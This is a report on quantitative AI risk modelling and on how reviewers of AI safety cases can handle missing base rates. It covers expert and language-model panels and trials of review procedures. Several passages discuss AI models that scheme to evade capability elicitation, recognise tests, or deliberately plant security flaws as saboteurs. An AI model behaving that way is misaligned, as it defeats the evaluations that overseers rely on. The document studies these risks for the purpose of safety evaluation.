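*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project that estimated the total yearly damage from an attack scenario. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these quantities for AI models of increasing ability, again using IDEA and the four-step question. To save time, they don't estimate steps that would succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

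*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, but human experts estimated only one, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. They had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of answers, each with a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons. They then had to review all 50 in a second round, after a discussion led by superforecasters. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

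The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. If one expert's estimate is twice another's for each of the three quantities, their totals will differ eightfold, even if they agree on the chance of success.

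Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed the human panel's answers and reported that a measure of the spread between experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. The experts moved towards one another but still disagreed considerably.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert whose colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts took little account of how far their guesses were from the others'. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

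To calculate the total, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges. It uses one expert at a time because someone who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Mixing different experts' answers would lose that connection and make very high totals look rarer than the experts believe.

The experts' most likely values also have to be converted into averages. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use the formula

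average = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) / 6.

If damage could be anywhere from $100,000 to $5 million and is most likely to be $500,000, the average is about $1.2 million. The upper limit therefore has a large effect on the total, although experts usually have the least evidence about it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions yet.

### Panels of language models

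Recruiting experts is the slowest part of all these procedures, so researchers have tried using language models instead of experts. In the safety-case study that tested rules for combining confidence, Barrett and colleagues also ran a Delphi panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and let them revise their answers for up to five rounds. The panel stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points.

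Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training cutoff. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could follow the news for months after that cutoff.

But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events were more likely than others. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the humans', which can improve calibration in the same way.

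Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a safety case on cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, although these defeaters were as different as attacks that stay secret and evaluators who give in to pressure. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme and get around attempts to elicit its abilities through training. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the results varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but it would be even if the panel answered "about two-thirds" out of habit.

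The panel also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Unlike Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who have been right, this rule may reward ignoring good arguments.

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models more thoroughly. They had panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence specialist, predict AI agents' scores on three sets of hacking tasks. When predicting an agent's score, the panels could see the other agents' results. The predictions of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the other agents' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

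They also checked whether the panels used the evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the panels' predictions were little better than noise, and on two of the three sets the correlation with the true scores was negative. With the names restored, the correlation on those two sets rose above 0.9. But the panels' ranges were unreliable and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The tests used only one round of answers, so they show that the models can predict test scores, but not that Delphi's feedback and revision improve their predictions.

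For risks with no known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by about 17. This only weakly supports GPT-5.1's answers, because answers close to Group A's are far from Group B's. On the ice-sheet question for 2050, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure.

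A panel of simulated experts also contains less variety than you would expect from its size. In the ransomware scenario, different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model rather than a new persona on the same model.

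Murray and colleagues used a panel of this kind, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the eight scenarios that their human experts didn't estimate. In the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the model's in some cases.

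In two other scenarios, the calculated expected damage was lower with current AI than without it, partly because the model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI. Cutting off the highest values lowers the average, even if the most likely value stays the same. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI was making these attacks less harmful.

The clearest advantage of model panels is that researchers can rerun them. The ransomware briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid gave $550,000 on average. When Lorenz and Fritz asked how large a ransom payment would be, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers clarified that the question covered only victims who paid, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. But Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding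 because they investigated a disagreement with the humans. If analysts correct a panel only when it disagrees with people, its later agreement with them is less impressive.

### From questions with answers to questions without

These trials mostly tested people and models on questions with close precedents. Reef experts could look up earlier surveys, and the model panels could see how similar AI agents had scored. The panels performed poorly when researchers hid the agents' names, which shows how much they relied on that information. Success on such questions may depend on finding and adjusting a suitable precedent, which reviewers can't do for an AI catastrophe.

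Cooke's weights could make an estimate worse if the calibration questions measure the wrong skill. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Equal weights give an average of about 5%. If the first expert gets 90% of the weight for doing much better on questions about next year's test scores, the average falls to 1.1%. If the second expert does better and gets the 90% instead, it rises to 9%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-range risks, so such scores give little reason to change the estimate eightfold.

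Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting another group's answers, avoids waiting for the outcome but doesn't show whether the other group is right.

Lorenz and Fritz suggest tests that don't require knowing the outcome. A panel's estimate should change in the right direction when the panel receives relevant evidence, and it shouldn't fall when the AI model in question becomes more capable. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts sometimes failed the second test by giving lower estimates for models that could solve harder tasks. Failing is a good reason to distrust a panel, but a panel whose estimates were always ten times too high could pass both tests, so passing is little evidence of how large the risk is.

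Researchers can also replace some of the guesses with measurements. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model's help and others attempt it without. If participants with the model built working malware in a safe test network much more often than those without it, Group B would have to explain why the result didn't apply to real criminals, and Group A would have to do so if the difference were small. Experts would still have to estimate how many criminals would try and how much damage they would do, but they would no longer have to use the model's score on a set of puzzles to guess how much it helps.

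## Trials of ways to organise a review

Elicitation procedures ask experts for numerical estimates, but a reviewer of a safety case starts from someone else's written argument and often has to agree on a grade with colleagues. Researchers have tested several ways to organise this work, mostly using conference papers, grant applications and quiz questions. Few of the researchers had missing probabilities in mind, but some of the methods work much better than others when probabilities are missing.

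### How far two committees differ

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* reports the results for the 166 papers that both committees finished judging in 2014.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

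The committees disagreed about 26% of all the papers, but committee 2 rejected almost half of the papers that committee 1 had accepted.

A larger experiment in 2021 gave much the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run the process again. NeurIPS (2021), which compared this result with chance, reported that the committees had accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, or 22.7% on average. Two committees that picked papers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees disagreed only about a third less than chance. If the conference had accepted only the papers that its committees recommended for special presentation, the committees would have done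 just 3% better than chance. They seem to have agreed more about which papers were poor than about which were the best.

Conference reviewers judge qualities such as originality and importance, which have no fixed threshold. That probably explains part of the disagreement between the committees, but they also had different members, and nobody knows which committee was right. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had no second committee, so readers can't tell how much the grades depend on who gave them.

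### Independent judgement before discussion

Discussion usually brings committee members' judgements closer together, but it can also widen the differences between committees. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scientists formed four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25. The NIH scale runs from 1 (best) to 9 and has an adjective for each number, but reviewers must decide for themselves how, say, "exceptional" differs from "outstanding". Three panel members scored each application alone, and rescored it if the panel discussed it.

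Before discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed little more than chance would predict, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Discussion raised this to 0.55, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10. For example, three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion and 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 after.

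Each panel seems to have worked out its own meaning for the scale. In one meeting, three reviewers announced a final score of 4, then all changed it to 5 after the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. Pier and colleagues could compare panels on only 12 applications, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But in an experiment in 2000 on reviews of medical care, discussion between two reviewers also raised their agreement with each other without raising their agreement with other pairs.

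Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) cite that experiment, among others, as a reason to test whether the first speaker sways everyone else (*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*). They used 1,544 papers at another machine learning conference, ICML 2020, on which reviewers had already submitted independent and differing scores. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second. The difference wasn't significant, and herding would have produced a higher acceptance rate in the first group.

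Writing down an opinion before a discussion may protect people from being swayed by whoever speaks first, an effect that some earlier experiments on group discussion did find. The ICML trial can't confirm this protection, because all its reviewers had written an opinion before the discussion.

Seeing other people's grades can also bias reviewers. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two field experiments in which 369 evaluators judged 97 research projects and then saw scores from other reviewers that were higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In a safety review, one reviewer's alarm at a gap in the evidence could therefore lead the others to lower their grades, including those who had noticed the same gap and had good reason to think it unimportant.

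If reviewers first work alone and write down the base rate they assume, the review has a record of each person's assumption, although this doesn't supply a missing base rate. Once a panel has talked, its members may share an assumption that a different panel would not have made.

### Separate scores before an overall verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend that committees delay their overall judgement. Kahneman and Sibony repeated the advice in *Noise*, their 2021 book with Cass Sunstein. The committee first names a handful of qualities that matter to the decision. Members then rate each quality on its own evidence, independently of the other ratings. They discuss the decision as a whole only once all the ratings are on display, unless someone has found a fact that settles it. The method has no formula for combining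 the ratings, so members use their intuition to make the final judgement.

The evidence for this method comes mainly from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall interview ratings with scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores also helped predict performance, and combining it with the average worked best. In dozens of later studies, structured interviews have outperformed unstructured ones. For the committee version, the article reports only that members of one venture capital firm liked it, and gives no measured results.

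*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) offers a closer comparison. The NIH had declined to adopt separate ratings for each criterion in grant proposals on the grounds that nobody had tried them on scientific material, so Arkes and colleagues tried them at conferences. Some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Participants who used the five criteria agreed with one another more closely in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four. With posters, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

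The closer agreement doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. Part of it could come from averaging, because an average of five ratings tends to vary less than a single rating.

Scoring the evidence separately from the risk should, in principle, help reviewers handle missing information. A reviewer who finds a gap can lower the evidence score without changing the risk estimate, which avoids counting the same doubt twice. No trial has checked whether reviewers keep the two judgements separate when the form allows it.

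### Considering the opposite and listing the unknowns

Another approach is to have people argue against their own answer before they say how sure they are. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared this with having people list information they lacked. The study gave 254 participants eight general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each. One group wrote down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. A second group wrote down two facts they didn't know that would have helped them choose. A third group just answered. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

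| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answered | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two techniques seem to work differently. Arguing for another answer left people as confident as before but helped them get more answers right, presumably because some of them corrected a mistake. Listing unknowns made people less confident.

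In a further experiment with 250 people, overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8 when people listed unknowns, and from 4.5 to 3.4 when they argued for the alternative. The difference between the two techniques was not statistically significant. Listing unknowns helped most on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food, and made little difference on others. Everyone answered without a technique first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change.

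The result from Walters and colleagues is the most relevant one for a reviewer who lacks a base rate, but it could easily mislead them. Walters and colleagues expect awareness of unknowns to move people towards the probability they would give if they knew nothing, which is 50% for a question with two answers. On a quiz, that shift corrects overconfidence. But a reviewer who starts by putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, then moves towards 50% after listing ten unknowns, has greatly raised the estimate without learning anything about the model. It is safer to use a list of unknowns to decide what to ask the developer for.

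The technique also depends on expertise, because people can list only the gaps they can recognise. Someone who has never heard that models can detect tests won't list that possibility, however long they think.

### Assigned opponents

Committees can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured conclusion. Walters and colleagues cite 1980 work by Schwenk and Cosier as evidence that this can reduce overconfidence. They also suggest that an opponent will persuade colleagues more easily by offering a concrete alternative than by complaining that information is missing. When reviewing a safety case, the opponent might describe exactly how a dangerous model could have produced the same test results.

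The closest figures from real reviewing come from the ICML trial. Papers whose harshest reviewer was asked to speak first did no worse than the others. But both groups of papers had critics who believed what they argued, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of adding someone who is assigned to argue against a paper.

An appointed opponent will object to a good safety case as well as a bad one, so the other reviewers have to judge each objection on its merits. The experiments by Lane and colleagues give some reason to worry that reviewers would react to the opponent's low grade instead.

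### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in Britain and the United States teach analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that combines several of these ideas. Analysts draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2, and drop evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. Then they add up only the negative ratings and prefer the explanation with the fewest points against it.

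That last rule can give strange results. If one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the second ranks higher, although four of the five pieces of evidence fit the first better.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to be trained in the technique and use it, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the man belonged to the third tribe, the Conda, and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest.

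| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

The trained analysts did more of what careful reasoning is supposed to involve but were no more accurate. Few of them used the base rates they were given, probably because the technique has no step for doing so. The base rates determined the answer, and a calculation without them puts the smallest tribe slightly ahead of the Conda, by 36% to 33%.

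Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the negative ratings, so the trial tested the technique as people use it rather than as its inventor designed it. The sample was also small. Defenders of the technique might also argue that real cases are messier than this puzzle, and that a table helps more when there is more to track. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. Their view seems more likely to be right, although this trial can't settle the question.

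A reviewer who fills in a detailed table of evidence and then concludes that an AI risk is low has also relied on a base rate that isn't in the table.

Dhami and colleagues point to a simpler alternative, which Lord, Lepper and Preston tested in a 1984 experiment. People were less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence if they first imagined how they would have reacted if the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. When a model passes a test, reviewers could ask themselves whether they would trust the test as much if the model had failed.

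### Correcting probabilities that don't add up

At the end of the same experiment, the analysts gave the probability that the man belonged to each of four tribes. He had to belong to exactly one, so the four numbers should have added up to 100%. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that their sum averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. When the analysts judged only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two numbers added up to about 100%, so splitting a possibility into parts had raised the total probability they gave it.

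Mandel and colleagues corrected the analysts' answers afterwards by replacing each set of probabilities with the nearest set that totalled 100%. For example, if an analyst says 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, taking five points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction reduced the average error, measured against the answers from Bayes' rule, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of just two or three analysts gave most of that gain.

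The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the correction mostly removes an arithmetical mistake and adds no knowledge about the tribes. When the researchers corrected random answers in the same way, the error still fell from 33 points to 21. Averaging did add something, because it steadily improved the order in which real analysts ranked the tribes but did not improve the ranking when the answers were random.

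Reviewers can check whether probabilities add up without knowing a base rate, so this method is unusually easy to apply to AI. Suppose a reviewer divides catastrophic risk into three routes that can't overlap and gives them 2%, 1% and 3%, but puts the total at 4% instead of 6%. The nearest consistent answer is 1.5%, 0.5% and 2.5%, with a total of 4.5%. The method is too crude for small probabilities, since subtracting half a percentage point from a route rated at 0.1% would reduce it to zero. With risks that small, it is better to show the reviewer the inconsistency and ask which number to change.

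### A short review form

Some of these parts can be combined into a form that a reviewer could complete for a single claim. Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new coding agent on its internal systems, and claims that the agent won't deliberately plant security flaws. The agent planted none in a series of test assignments that gave it the chance to. To check the test, the developer trained 20 models to plant flaws. The test caught 15 of them and flagged none of 20 ordinary models. The developer's board will accept at most a 1% chance that the agent would deliberately plant flaws.

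In the table, "tested" would mean a controlled trial with people reviewing AI safety claims. No step has had one.

| Step | Entry for this claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill in the form alone, before any discussion | Each reviewer keeps the first version | Tested only in other fields |
| 2. List the missing quantities | How often such agents are saboteurs; how often a real saboteur would recognise the test; how many other tests the developer ran | Tested only in other fields |
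| 3. Grade the evidence separately from the risk | Moderate for behaviour in tests, weak for behaviour at work | Tested only in other fields |
| 4. Give the verdict under a low, middle and high base rate | Accept, accept, reject | Untested |
| 5. State what evidence would change the verdict | Signs that saboteurs often recognise the test; a second, different test | Untested |

In step 2, the reviewer should also note who could fill each gap. Nobody knows how often such agents are saboteurs, but the developer knows how many tests it ran, so the reviewer can ask. The developer could also search the records of its 20 trained saboteurs for signs that they recognised the test. This would take a few days and might matter a great deal.

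The grades in step 3 differ because the trained saboteurs may not resemble a real one. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly distinguished behaviour in tests from behaviour in deployment.

Step 4 uses the likelihood ratio. In the developer's trial, all of the ordinary models and a quarter of the saboteurs passed, so a pass is four times as likely if the agent is safe.

| Base rate of saboteurs | Chance that this agent is one | Verdict at the board's 1% limit |
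|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | Accept |
| 2% | 0.5% | Accept |
| 20% | 5.9% | Reject |

The three base rates are invented, as they would be in a real review. Reviewers should choose them before seeing the test results, or they will be tempted to pick rates that give the verdict they want. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested whether people who see three verdicts make better decisions than people who see one.

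In step 5, the reviewer works out the point at which each verdict would change. At the middle base rate, the risk exceeds 1% if real saboteurs pass the test about half the time instead of a quarter. With only 20 trained saboteurs, sampling error could hide a rate almost that high, and a model that recognises the test could easily exceed it. At the high base rate, a second test would have to be independent of the first and have a likelihood ratio of at least 6.2 to bring the risk below 1%. Analysts in the competing-hypotheses trial also had to name future evidence that would support or undermine their conclusion, and 18 of the 25 did so. But this was one of eight steps, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

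Many people in the gallery experiment settled on the middle of a range, and the board may likewise read only the middle row of the table. The form should therefore also give the base rate at which the verdict changes, which is about 3.9% here.
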